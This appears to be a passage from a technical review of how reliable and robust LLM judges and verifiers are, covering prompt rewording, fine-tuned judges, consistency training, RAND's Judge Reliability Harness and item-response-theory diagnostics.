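No published study appears to have tested whether the cross-family advantage persists when the verifier prompt is reworded. Lu and colleagues used the same prompt for every verifier, in which the verifier is a teacher evaluating a student's answer and must judge whether it is factually accurate, soundly reasoned and complete. This role could affect the result, because a verifier told that a strong model's solution is a student's work may be more likely to reject it than one given a neutral prompt.

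The team also fixed the temperature at 0.7 and the limit at 8,192 tokens for both solvers and verifiers, and discarded replies without a boxed answer. A reasoning model that reaches the limit before finishing leaves no answer to assess, and this probably happens most often on hard problems. Discarding these replies may therefore make the model's measured accuracy too high and its remaining errors unrepresentative. Zhou and colleagues instead counted each unreadable verdict as half an acceptance.

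The closest tests of rewording looked at related findings and did not compare self-verification with cross-family verification. Zhou and colleagues tried three verification prompts with one verifier, and errors from stronger solvers were harder to detect under all three. Awuni and colleagues replaced their rubric with a neutral system prompt, and the average family preference barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.3 points. Both results suggest that the general pattern is not specific to one prompt.

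The size of a verifier's error rates can certainly depend on the wording. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested four models that check whether citations are real. Under the default prompt, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 58.0% of genuine citations as fake, and under a terse one it flagged 21.2%. Across the four models, changing the prompt altered 17.4% of verdicts, although the ranking behind the paper's main claim stayed the same. (A genuine citation flagged as fake corresponds to a correct solution rejected, so this is a change in the true positive rate as defined above.)

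A shift of that size does not necessarily change verifier gain, which for a given solver depends only on the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate. If a stricter wording halves both rates, the accuracy of the accepted solutions stays the same, though the solver needs more attempts. The cross-family advantage would disappear only if rewording improved the ratio more for self-verification than for cross-family verification. This could happen because self-verification starts with more false acceptances. In the earlier example, adding an instruction to look for an error before accepting might lower a self-verifier's false positive rate from 0.60 to 0.30 and leave an unrelated verifier's rate at 0.30. If both still accepted 90% of correct solutions, their verifier gains would be equal.

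## Fine-tuned judges

Most of the judges discussed so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. A developer can also make a *fine-tuned judge* by further training a model, usually a small open one, on examples of judging. Such a judge is cheap to run, and because its owner holds a copy of the model, no outside provider can change or withdraw it. But it may become less reliable when the prompt, target model or questions differ from those in its training data.

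### How developers train a judge

Training starts from items with known verdicts, such as a mathematics question with one correct and one incorrect answer. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe three ways to use them:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** A stronger model, the *teacher*, judges each item several times. The developer keeps the replies that reach the known verdict and trains the judge to reproduce them.
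- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** The developer also keeps the teacher's wrong replies and pairs each with a right one. Training makes the right reply more probable relative to the wrong one.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The judge writes its own replies and receives a reward when the verdict is right, so this method needs no teacher.

The wrong replies in DPO need not be real mistakes. For its judge Selene Mini, which it describes in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the company Atla had a model argue once for the right verdict and once for a wrong one. Training then minimised the sum of two terms:

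loss = DPO loss − α × log P(right reply)

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two replies, and training can widen that gap just by making the wrong reply less likely. The second term also makes the right reply more likely. Atla set α, the weight of this term, to 1.

### Early judges and unfamiliar formats

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran four early fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two answers, Prometheus to score a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for the three pairwise tests and the correlation with reference scores for the Prometheus test:

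| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

(GPT-4 supplied the reference verdicts for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, which may flatter its results there.)

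The largest drops occurred when a judge trained to score answers had to compare them, or the reverse. Prometheus chose the better answer in 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the two scores, it was right 54.2% of the time. The unfamiliar format therefore accounts for about half of the gap between Prometheus and JudgeLM. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, but it is also the larger model.

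Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned the judges into narrow classifiers. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a model about one-twentieth the size, on the same data. It came close to the published judges or beat them on three of the four test sets.

Some instructions also had little effect on Auto-J and Prometheus. On tests of factual accuracy and toxicity, both did about as well with their general prompt as with one written for the task, and often slightly better. The one clear exception, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention, was a prompt about safety that raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%.

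A judge that ignores its instruction would do very well on a test of rewording, so it helps to also include a change that should alter the verdict. Weng and colleagues did this with strict and lenient safety policies.

The evidence on prompting techniques is weaker. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept their usual output format even when the prompt asked for an explanation first. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%, but it also cut GPT-4's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the drop is not specific to fine-tuned judges.

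### A judge trained on many formats

Selene Mini had much more varied training than the judges in Huang's study. Atla fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 577,000 examples from 16 datasets, which covered pairwise choices, numerical scores and yes-or-no labels in a variety of prompt templates. In 70% of the examples, a critique came before the verdict, and the rest had only the verdict.

Atla then ran Selene Mini on RewardBench under several prompt formats, including Markdown, JSON, simplified instructions and a version in which the judge lists each answer's strengths and weaknesses before giving a verdict. Atla reports that Selene Mini beat the Llama model it was fine-tuned from under every format, and that its scores varied little between formats. In the main results, Selene Mini scored 89.1% and the Llama model scored 75.0%.

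This is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence about layout than about wording, because the JSON, Markdown and strengths-and-weaknesses prompts share nearly the same evaluation rules. Atla also compared only average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

### Sensitivity to wording before and after training

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tested the same models before and after fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of training better than comparing different judges does. The models decided whether a passage was relevant to a search query, which is close to the task of a judge with two labels, although they were not judging the output of other models.

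Choi trained each model on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages with a single fixed instruction. The test used ten other wordings, which GPT-5.5 drafted and Choi screened by hand. For each wording, Choi ranked the passages by how much more probable the model made the label "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". No parser was involved, so formatting errors could not affect the results. The quality of the ranking, M, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top results (nDCG@10). Sensitivity to wording is the standard deviation of M over the ten wordings:

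S = √(Σ(M_k − M̄)² / 9)

Here M_k is the quality under wording k and M̄ is the average. Choi repeated the training three times per instruction and averaged S over the runs:

| Model | S before training | S after training on instruction A | S after training on instruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
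| Gemma 2 9B | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

Training cut the two smaller Qwen3 models' sensitivity to wording by more than half. Depending on the wording, the quality of the 1.7B model's rankings ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 before training and from 0.48 to 0.55 after training on instruction A. A plausible explanation is that the untrained model depended on the prompt to specify the task, and training taught it the task directly.

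For Qwen3 8B, neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions is, at 0.010 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.017). Instruction A briefly asks whether the passage answers the query, and instruction B adds a detailed definition that excludes passages that are on topic but don't answer it. A third instruction with a similar definition produced almost the same difference from A. Gemma 2 9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral 7B showed none.

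The test wordings may favour instruction A. Both wordings that Choi prints ask whether the passage answers the query, as A does, and neither includes the longer definition. After training on B, Qwen3 8B's ranking quality was lowest under the shorter wording, at 0.690, compared with 0.702 before any training.

Like Atla's comparison, S covers only average quality, so it can be near zero even if each wording puts different passages at the top.

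In a second experiment, on product search, Qwen3 8B seemed to become more sensitive after training when it wrote out its answer, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. Choi concludes that measured sensitivity depends on how the verdict is obtained. But the changes are tiny. The accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests 600 test items. If so, the largest increase in S, from 0.012 to 0.017, corresponds to three items.

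One of the ten test wordings in this experiment, the first, was also the training instruction. After training, the model was right 70.3% of the time under that wording and 65.7% to 68.3% of the time under the others. Across the other nine, the spread fell from 0.012 before training to about 0.008 afterwards, so in this case the model became steadier across unfamiliar wordings.

### One model at 0% and 73%

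A fine-tuned model can also fail under a new prompt by answering in the wrong format. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) had models read about a planned product or policy change and choose one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. Their choice is a forecast, not a verdict on another model's output, but the software scores it like a verdict, by exact match with a known label. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B got 8 of 11 cases right (73%) with the application's own prompt and none with a generic prompt.

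Khedar and colleagues attribute the whole difference to format. Under the generic prompt, the models gave actions such as "delay_release" and "proceed_with_mitigations", which are not on the list and therefore counted as wrong. The effect on accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − η) × accuracy among valid answers

where η is the share of answers outside the five allowed actions. If η is 1, accuracy is zero however good the model's judgement is.

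The paper doesn't report η for the generic prompt, so its explanation is an inference, though probably a correct one. If the model's valid answers were still right 73% of the time, three valid answers would all be wrong only about 2% of the time (0.27³). So nearly all of the 11 answers were probably invalid, unless the generic prompt also made the model's valid answers less accurate. A parser that read "delay_release" as "delay" might have recovered some correct answers.

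In a larger test with 50 cases, adding definitions of the five actions to the application's prompt raised the same fine-tuned model's accuracy from 62% to 78%. All its answers were valid with both prompts, so the gain did not come from better formatting. The longer prompt is not a paraphrase, because the definitions add information. Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning gained only 2 points from the definitions, which suggests that the fine-tuned model could still use new instructions.

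The same training recipe cut the accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 46% to 6%. Of its 50 answers, 35 were invalid. Format was not the only problem, because only 3 of the 15 valid answers were right, which is no better than guessing among five actions.

### Judging answers from newer models

A judge trained on answers from older chatbots may have to assess answers from newer ones. Singh and colleagues simulated this with two groups of target models. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker and mostly older group solved 17% to 26% of problems, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same target model. It earned credit only if it picked the correct answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

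The team fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B) with SFT, DPO and a combination of the two, using GPT-4o as the teacher. They trained one version of each judge on 70,000 items with weaker answers and another on 70,000 with stronger answers, then tested both on 2,500 pairs of weaker answers and 2,500 pairs of stronger ones. The questions were the same for both kinds of answer.

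If Weak and Strong stand for the judges trained on weaker and stronger answers, the main measures are:

- **Future-proofing:** Weak's accuracy on stronger answers minus its accuracy on weaker answers.
- **Refresh advantage:** Strong's accuracy on stronger answers minus Weak's accuracy on the same answers.
- **Backward compatibility:** Strong's accuracy on weaker answers minus Weak's accuracy on the same answers.
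- **Question generalisation:** a judge's accuracy on new questions minus its accuracy on new answers to questions from its training set.

The paper's raw accuracies give these values for DeepScaleR, in percentage points:

| Judge and training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | New questions, Weak | New questions, Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
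| Llama 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama 8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 | −9.4 |
| Mistral 24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 | −10.2 |

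The future-proofing values are all negative, but they do not show that the judges' training had gone out of date. The base models, before any training as judges, also did worse on the stronger answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was 3.5 points for the base models and 3.6 for the fine-tuned judges. Errors by stronger models are probably harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found with verifiers. Singh and colleagues instead take the negative values to mean that judges trained on older answers struggle with newer ones.

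The refresh advantage is better evidence, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Training on stronger answers helped in all nine cases, by at most 2 points with SFT alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points when the training included DPO. Judges trained on stronger answers did worse on weaker answers, by 1.1 points on average, so stronger answers were not simply better training material. With 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so many of the backward-compatibility values may be due to chance.

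The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more from up-to-date training. But the raw accuracies show that gain for Ministral 8B with both methods. With DPO alone, the two models gained about the same (4.4 and 4.3 points), so the mathematics results do not support the conclusion.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two Mistral-family judges on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. The effects were smaller. Future-proofing ranged from −1.8 to −0.1, the refresh advantage from +1.3 to +4.4, and backward compatibility from −0.2 to +1.4.

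### Updating an old judge

Instead of training a new judge from the beginning, a developer can continue training the old one on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO and report that it removed most of the benefit of starting again for Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B. Their raw accuracies on the stronger answers give a different picture:

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge after further training | New judge |
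|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The new judge still led by about 4 points in each case. Further training brought Ministral 8B's future-proofing score closer to zero, from −1.6 to −0.4. The score is a difference between two accuracies, and it improved only because the judge became less accurate on the weaker answers.

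The update was one pass through the stronger answers, while the new judges had three passes. A longer update might have closed more of the gap.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The judges did worse on new questions in 17 of the 18 comparisons in the DeepScaleR table, by up to 10.2 points. Both test sets contained new answers, so the judges could not have memorised them. But they may have remembered the correct result for a question seen in training, which would make it easy to recognise the right solution.

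Singh and colleagues conclude that the judges struggle to generalise to new questions, but most of what the judges learned did carry over. Mistral 24B with both methods scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on new ones, where it had scored 38.0% before training. Because of this drop, a developer who tests a judge on questions from its own training set will get too optimistic a result.

All of these results come from a single judge prompt at temperature zero. They show how a judge performs on new answers and questions, but not whether its gains hold when the prompt is reworded.

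### Rewarding a judge for consistency

Developers can also reward consistency directly. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained pairwise judges with reinforcement learning, using the judge's own verdicts instead of human labels. In each round, the judge compares the same two answers eight times. The software averages the votes, counting −1 for answer 1 and +1 for answer 2. It then adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label.

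Suppose five of the eight votes favour answer 1, for an average of −0.25. If the earlier labels were answer 2, answer 2 and answer 1, their average is +0.33. The sum is +0.08, so the label is answer 2, even though most of the current votes were for answer 1. The three replies that chose answer 2 earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn −1. A reply that matches the label earns another 0.1 if its explanation is among those most similar to the rest.

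The method therefore rewards agreement between repeated samples, between rounds of training and between explanations. It reduced position bias even though it does not compare verdicts across answer orders or wordings. On RewardBench, the ordinary accuracy of Qwen3 4B rose from 78.6% to 80.3%, while the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2%. The gap between these figures therefore shrank from 8.9 points to 6.1. Reinforcement learning with human labels barely changed the gap, leaving it at 8.6 points.

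Agreement does not guarantee that a label is right. Liang and colleagues found that 80% of the labels matched human preferences at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps, so training still rewarded some wrong verdicts. The claim that the method needs no human labels also needs qualifying, because the team used human labels to remove items that the judge already got right in all eight attempts.

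Liang and colleagues show one prompt template and report no test with reworded prompts, so it is unknown whether their training also makes the judge more consistent across wordings. Future work could spread the eight comparisons over several wordings and then test the judge on wordings it had not seen. Choi cites general training methods that vary the instruction in a similar way, and Liao and colleagues used a related reward to make verdicts on sets of rules more consistent. But a judge rewarded only for giving the same verdict across wordings could earn the reward by ignoring the instruction, so the training would also need pairs of prompts that call for different verdicts.

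## Software and statistical models for testing a judge

Because robustness varies so much between tasks and models, a team that relies on a judge needs to run its own tests on that judge. Two tools published in 2026 can help. The Judge Reliability Harness, free software from the research institute RAND, edits the responses a judge assesses and checks whether its scores change when they should. Choi, Park and colleagues instead make small changes to the judge prompt, then use a statistical model from educational testing to see whether the judge's scale has shifted.

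### How the harness tests a judge

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe four stages:

1. The software loads items from a benchmark and gives them a common format: a request, a response and an expected score.
2. A language model edits the responses, and another model checks the edits. A person can then accept, correct or reject each one.
3. The judge scores the edited responses.
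4. The software calculates how often the judge's score matches the expected one.

The tests differ in what the editing model changes:

| Test | Change to the response | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | Rewritten to deserve the opposite label | Reverse its verdict |
| Layout (three tests) | Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | Keep its score |
| Paraphrase | New wording, same meaning | Keep its score |
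| Length (two tests) | Longer or shorter, same content | Keep its score |
| Repeated sampling | None | Keep its score |
| Score levels | Written to deserve a particular score | Give that score |
| Agent transcripts | Edited to break the rules, or to follow them | Fail or pass the transcript |

Agent transcripts record many steps, so editing them takes more work. According to RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide*, one model plans which of the agent's messages to change, and another rewrites them one at a time using a running summary. A third model can check that the finished transcript breaks or follows the rules as intended.

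All these tests change the item but not the judge prompt, so they cannot show whether a verdict stays the same when the instruction is reworded. Weng and colleagues tested this by rewriting safety policies.

### Results on four benchmarks

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the benchmarks use single responses: HarmBench and FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety, have two labels, and PERSUADE has school essays scored from 1 to 6. The table gives the average share of matching scores for the four judges:

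| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copies | 68.2% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
| Blank lines | 61.7% | 72.5% | 35.0% |
| Extra spaces | 55.0% | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| Indentation | 50.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | not reported | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Label flip | 63.3% | 50.0% | not tested |

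On HarmBench and PERSUADE, scores were lower after layout changes than after paraphrase, which supports Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more damage. On FORTRESS, however, scores were much lower after paraphrase than after any layout change.

According to RAND's *User Guide*, the software compares the judge's score with an expected score, which for HarmBench and PERSUADE comes from people. A judge that gives an essay 3 both before and after an edit therefore fails if the human score is 4, so a low score in this table does not necessarily mean that the edit changed the judge's verdict. The judges matched only 37.5% of the human scores on unedited essays, and they matched more after every edit except blank lines. Stray spaces are very unlikely to make a judge better at marking essays, so the PERSUADE results are poor evidence that layout changes make judges less accurate.

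If the dataset does not contain expected scores, the software can use the judge's own scores on the original responses instead. This setting is better for tests in which the score should stay the same.

The samples are also very small. Dev and colleagues report ten items each for HarmBench, FORTRESS and PERSUADE, although HarmBench percentages such as 53.3% and 93.3% are possible with 15 items but not with ten. If a judge matches six scores out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Averaging four judges helps only a little, because they all scored the same items.

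On HarmBench, the average also obscures an odd difference between judges. Llama 4 Maverick matched 38% of the expected labels on unedited copies and 93% on copies with added spaces, while the other three judges fell from an average of 78% to 42%. The two sets of copies may come from different items, since the software samples the unedited ones separately. GPT-4o mini made the layout edits and may also have changed some words by mistake. An ordinary program could add the spaces without that risk.

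### Two labels, six levels and the choice of judge

Averaged over all judges and tests, the match rate was 65% on HarmBench, 70% on FORTRESS and 48% on PERSUADE. Dev and colleagues conclude that judges are more robust when they give binary labels than when they choose among several levels. But random guessing would match about half the labels on a two-label task and a sixth of the scores on a six-level one. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, gives about 0.30 for HarmBench, 0.41 for FORTRESS and 0.37 for PERSUADE. The correction is rough, because it assumes all scores are equally common, but it removes most of the apparent advantage of binary labels.

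Requiring an exact match is also a strict test for essay scores. On new essays written to deserve particular scores, the judges' scores were off by an average of only 0.23 to 0.48 points.

Part of the difference in scores between scales may arise after the model has formed its judgement. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of open models that score differently on a 1-to-5 scale than with true-or-false labels. It finds a signal of quality, shared across formats, that passes through separate, fragile stages for each format. A comparison of scales therefore partly measures how well the model converts its judgement into the requested format.

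No judge came first on every benchmark, but Llama 4 Maverick came close. It led on HarmBench and FORTRESS, was less than a point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on PERSUADE, and tied for first with GPT-4o on AgentHarm, the benchmark of agent transcripts. It was also by far the cheapest.

AgentHarm had 16 transcripts for each of its two tests. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 transcripts edited to break the rules, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. On transcripts that should pass, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 12 and the others 15. These gaps of three transcripts could easily be chance. (Opus replaced Sonnet in this test because Sonnet's recorded scores often contradicted its written reasoning.)

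The need for human review is clearer. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that the software had edited so that they broke the rules, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training limited what it wrote. Without this review, a team would have blamed the judge for many faults in the test.

### Larger tests of layout and typing errors

Dev and colleagues suggest that typing errors may disrupt judges more than changes in meaning do, but the harness does not test typing errors. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, did so with 3,822 responses. Four judges decided whether each response favoured one of two people or neither, and the team compared each judge's verdict with its own verdict on the clean text:

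| Judge | Changed by lost punctuation and capitals | Changed by typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% |

These results are for a realistic level of noise, with about three words in ten selected for a typing error. The changes are much smaller than the HarmBench drops in the harness study, although neither edit is the same as adding spaces or indentation.

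When the weaker judges changed a verdict, it was mostly from neutral to favouring one person. With typing errors, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in that direction on 240 responses and in the other direction on only 2. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24. A team using a weak judge on messy text would therefore overestimate bias. Ryu and colleagues assume that the noise left the meaning intact but did not check this with readers.

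Visible formatting can matter more than stray characters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on 30 pairs of responses with equivalent content. In each pair, one response had headings, bullets and bold type, and the other was in plain prose. Four of the five judges almost always preferred the formatted version. Human readers agreed with one another on only 53% of the pairs, little more than chance, so the judges' preference does not reflect a shared human one.

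Some systems are less sensitive. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), spelling errors noticeably affected one automated scoring system only when more than 30% of characters were wrong. Padding an answer with meaningless text had little effect, and duplicating text usually lowered the score.

### The graded response model

None of these tests shows whether a change to the judge prompt has shifted the judge's standard. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with item response theory, a method used in exams to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. The paper treats the responses being judged as the students and the versions of the judge prompt as the questions.

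The *graded response model* is the form of the theory for ordered scores. The probability that prompt version p gives response j a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the quality of the response, β_pk is the *threshold* for score k, and α_p is the *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the prompt separates good responses from bad ones. It is as if the judge forms an impression equal to the response's quality plus random error, then gives the highest score whose threshold the impression reaches. A higher discrimination means a smaller error.

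The statistical model gives each version of the prompt its own thresholds and discrimination, but keeps each response's quality the same across versions. If scores are lower with one version, an analyst can therefore attribute the drop to the prompt instead of the responses.

Suppose three responses have qualities of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The original prompt has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a score of 4. The table shows the probability of scoring at least 4 under this prompt and after two possible changes:

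| Quality | Original prompt | Threshold rises to 1.0 | Discrimination falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 50% |

When the threshold rises, the judge becomes stricter and the average pass rate falls from 50% to 35%, but the responses keep their order. When the discrimination falls, the average pass rate stays the same but the judge separates good responses from bad ones less clearly. Raw agreement between the two prompts would fall in both cases, so it would not show which change had occurred.

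### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi and colleagues compared each original prompt with three altered versions. The first has typos in up to five important words, such as "SJON" for "JSON". The second has up to three extra line breaks, and the third replaces five verbs or adjectives with synonyms.

Most of the synonyms are harmless, such as "assess" for "evaluate". But the HelpSteer-2 prompt asks how "sophisticated" a response is, and the synonym used there is "complex". A long-winded response can be complex without being sophisticated, so a change in the judge's score may be justified.

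The study uses two measures of consistency. For the first, the team calculates how much quality varies among responses with the same score, and averages this over the scores to get V for each version of the prompt. Then

C_V = standard deviation of V / mean of V

taken over the four versions. A C_V of at most 0.10 counts as acceptable. The other measure, marginal reliability (ρ), is the share of variation in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be at least 0.70. A high ρ does not mean that the judge is right. "Quality" in this model is whatever the judge's scores under the four prompts have in common, so a judge that consistently rewarded length could do well.

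C_V can also miss the shift that the model can detect. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and a judge passes every response above a threshold. If a rewording lowers the threshold from 0.5 to −0.5, the pass rate rises from 31% to 69%. But the group that passes under each wording is a mirror image of the group that fails under the other, so V is identical for both wordings and C_V is zero. A team worried about strictness should therefore compare the thresholds.

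Choi and colleagues avoid comparing thresholds between judges because some judges never use part of the scale. This is less of a problem when comparing versions of a prompt for a single judge, if the judge uses the same scores under every version. A related method, the many-facet Rasch model, includes a separate term for each rater's severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) cites several studies that apply this model to language models as raters.

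### Results for seven judges

The seven judges came from four model families: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. They scored summaries, dialogue, answers to users' questions and AI-generated images on 20 criteria in total. Only about 15 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion passed both tests.

Larger models were often steadier on text. GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.06 for the fluency of summaries, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. Choi and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent, but their results include exceptions, such as the coherence of answers to users' questions, where the larger Qwen3 had a C_V of 0.78 and the smaller one 0.21.

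No judge passed the test on images, where C_V ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. ρ was still between 0.80 and 0.96, so the judges apparently ranked the images consistently but used the scale differently from one prompt to the next.

Reliability was lowest, at 0.34 to 0.53, for judging whether a dialogue reply was understandable. Choi and colleagues treat low ρ as a limitation of the model, but this criterion has only two labels. If nearly every reply is understandable, the scores contain little information about quality, however good the judge is.

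Conflicting instructions may also have affected some results. The printed prompt for summaries gives a rating scale of 1 to 3 and later one of 1 to 5, and the dialogue prompt has a similar conflict.

In another experiment on dialogue, more detailed definitions of the criteria often made judges steadier. Also asking for reasoning had mixed effects, lowering GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01 but raising GPT-4o-mini's C_V on all five criteria.

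### Measuring agreement with humans separately

Choi and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with people only after it has passed the consistency tests, but they report the comparison for every judge. One measure takes the gap in estimated quality between the responses the judge scored highest and lowest, and divides it by the same gap for human raters. This ratio was above 1 in nearly every case and reached 4.40 for the visual quality of edited images.

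The other measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one set of quality estimates would have to move to match the other set's distribution. It ignores which response has which estimate. If people rate three responses −1, 0 and 1 and the judge rates them 1, 0 and −1, the distance is zero even though the judge has reversed the order.

A judge can have a smaller distance from people on one task than on another and still agree with them less on individual items. Llama 4 Scout had a distance of 0.33 for the visual quality of one set of images and 0.55 for the factual consistency of summaries, but its scores had a correlation with human scores of −0.02 for the images and 0.67 for the summaries. A team should check agreement on individual items before it concludes that a judge shares people's standards.

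### Faults that each approach can find

| Fault | Harness | Graded response model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge passes a response whose meaning has been reversed | Yes | No |
| Blank lines in a response change its score | Yes, if compared with the judge's own original score | No |
| The judge overlooks a broken rule in an agent's transcript | Yes | No |
| A typing error in the judge prompt makes the judge stricter | No | Yes, in the thresholds |
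| The judge prompt separates good and bad responses less clearly after an edit | No | Yes, in the discrimination |
| The judge changes its score when nothing has changed | Yes, if compared with its own earlier score | Only if the team adds a repeat |

Neither study tested a full rewording of the judge prompt, such as the paraphrases in JudgeSense. Choi and colleagues exclude these because they regard a prompt with rewritten sentences as a new measuring instrument that needs its own consistency test. However, the statistical model can include any prompt that uses the same scale. A team could add its own paraphrases, along with an exact repeat of the original prompt to subtract repeat noise, and give the full set to every judge it is considering.

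## Designing a full robustness test

A full robustness test gives every wording to every judge, which statisticians call a *crossed design*. This lets a researcher separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the judge. Suppose a team sends the same 400 requests to two chatbots, X and Y, and prompts a judge to label each reply as a failure or not. The judge labels 20% of X's replies as failures, and the team wants to know how far to trust that figure and the comparison with Y.

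### The steps in order

The team should settle all nine steps before it sends the first prompt to a judge.

1. State the conclusion that the test has to protect. "Y fails more often than X" requires only a stable order, but "X fails on fewer than 25% of requests" requires a stable rate. A team that skips this step can end up citing a stable ranking in support of an unstable rate.

2. Write several wordings and have people confirm that they ask for the same decision. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who rate language learners' writing, recommends six to ten paraphrases and approval by two experts. Paraphrases that alter the criteria make a judge look too unstable, and near-copies make it look too stable. Kishore also lets the output format vary, but it is safer to test that separately, because a new format affects the parser too. One extra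 prompt with a deliberately stricter standard, like the ones Weng and colleagues used, will expose a judge that ignores its instructions.

3. Choose judges from several families, including a fine-tuned one. Judges often share errors, especially within a family, so agreement among close relatives proves little. A fine-tuned judge tends to fail in other ways, for example by answering in the wrong format. If the team holds its own copy, it can also keep that judge unchanged as a reference when a provider updates the others.

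4. Run every wording on every judge. Otherwise a strict wording can make a judge look strict, as may have happened to GLM-5 in Zhang's second experiment.

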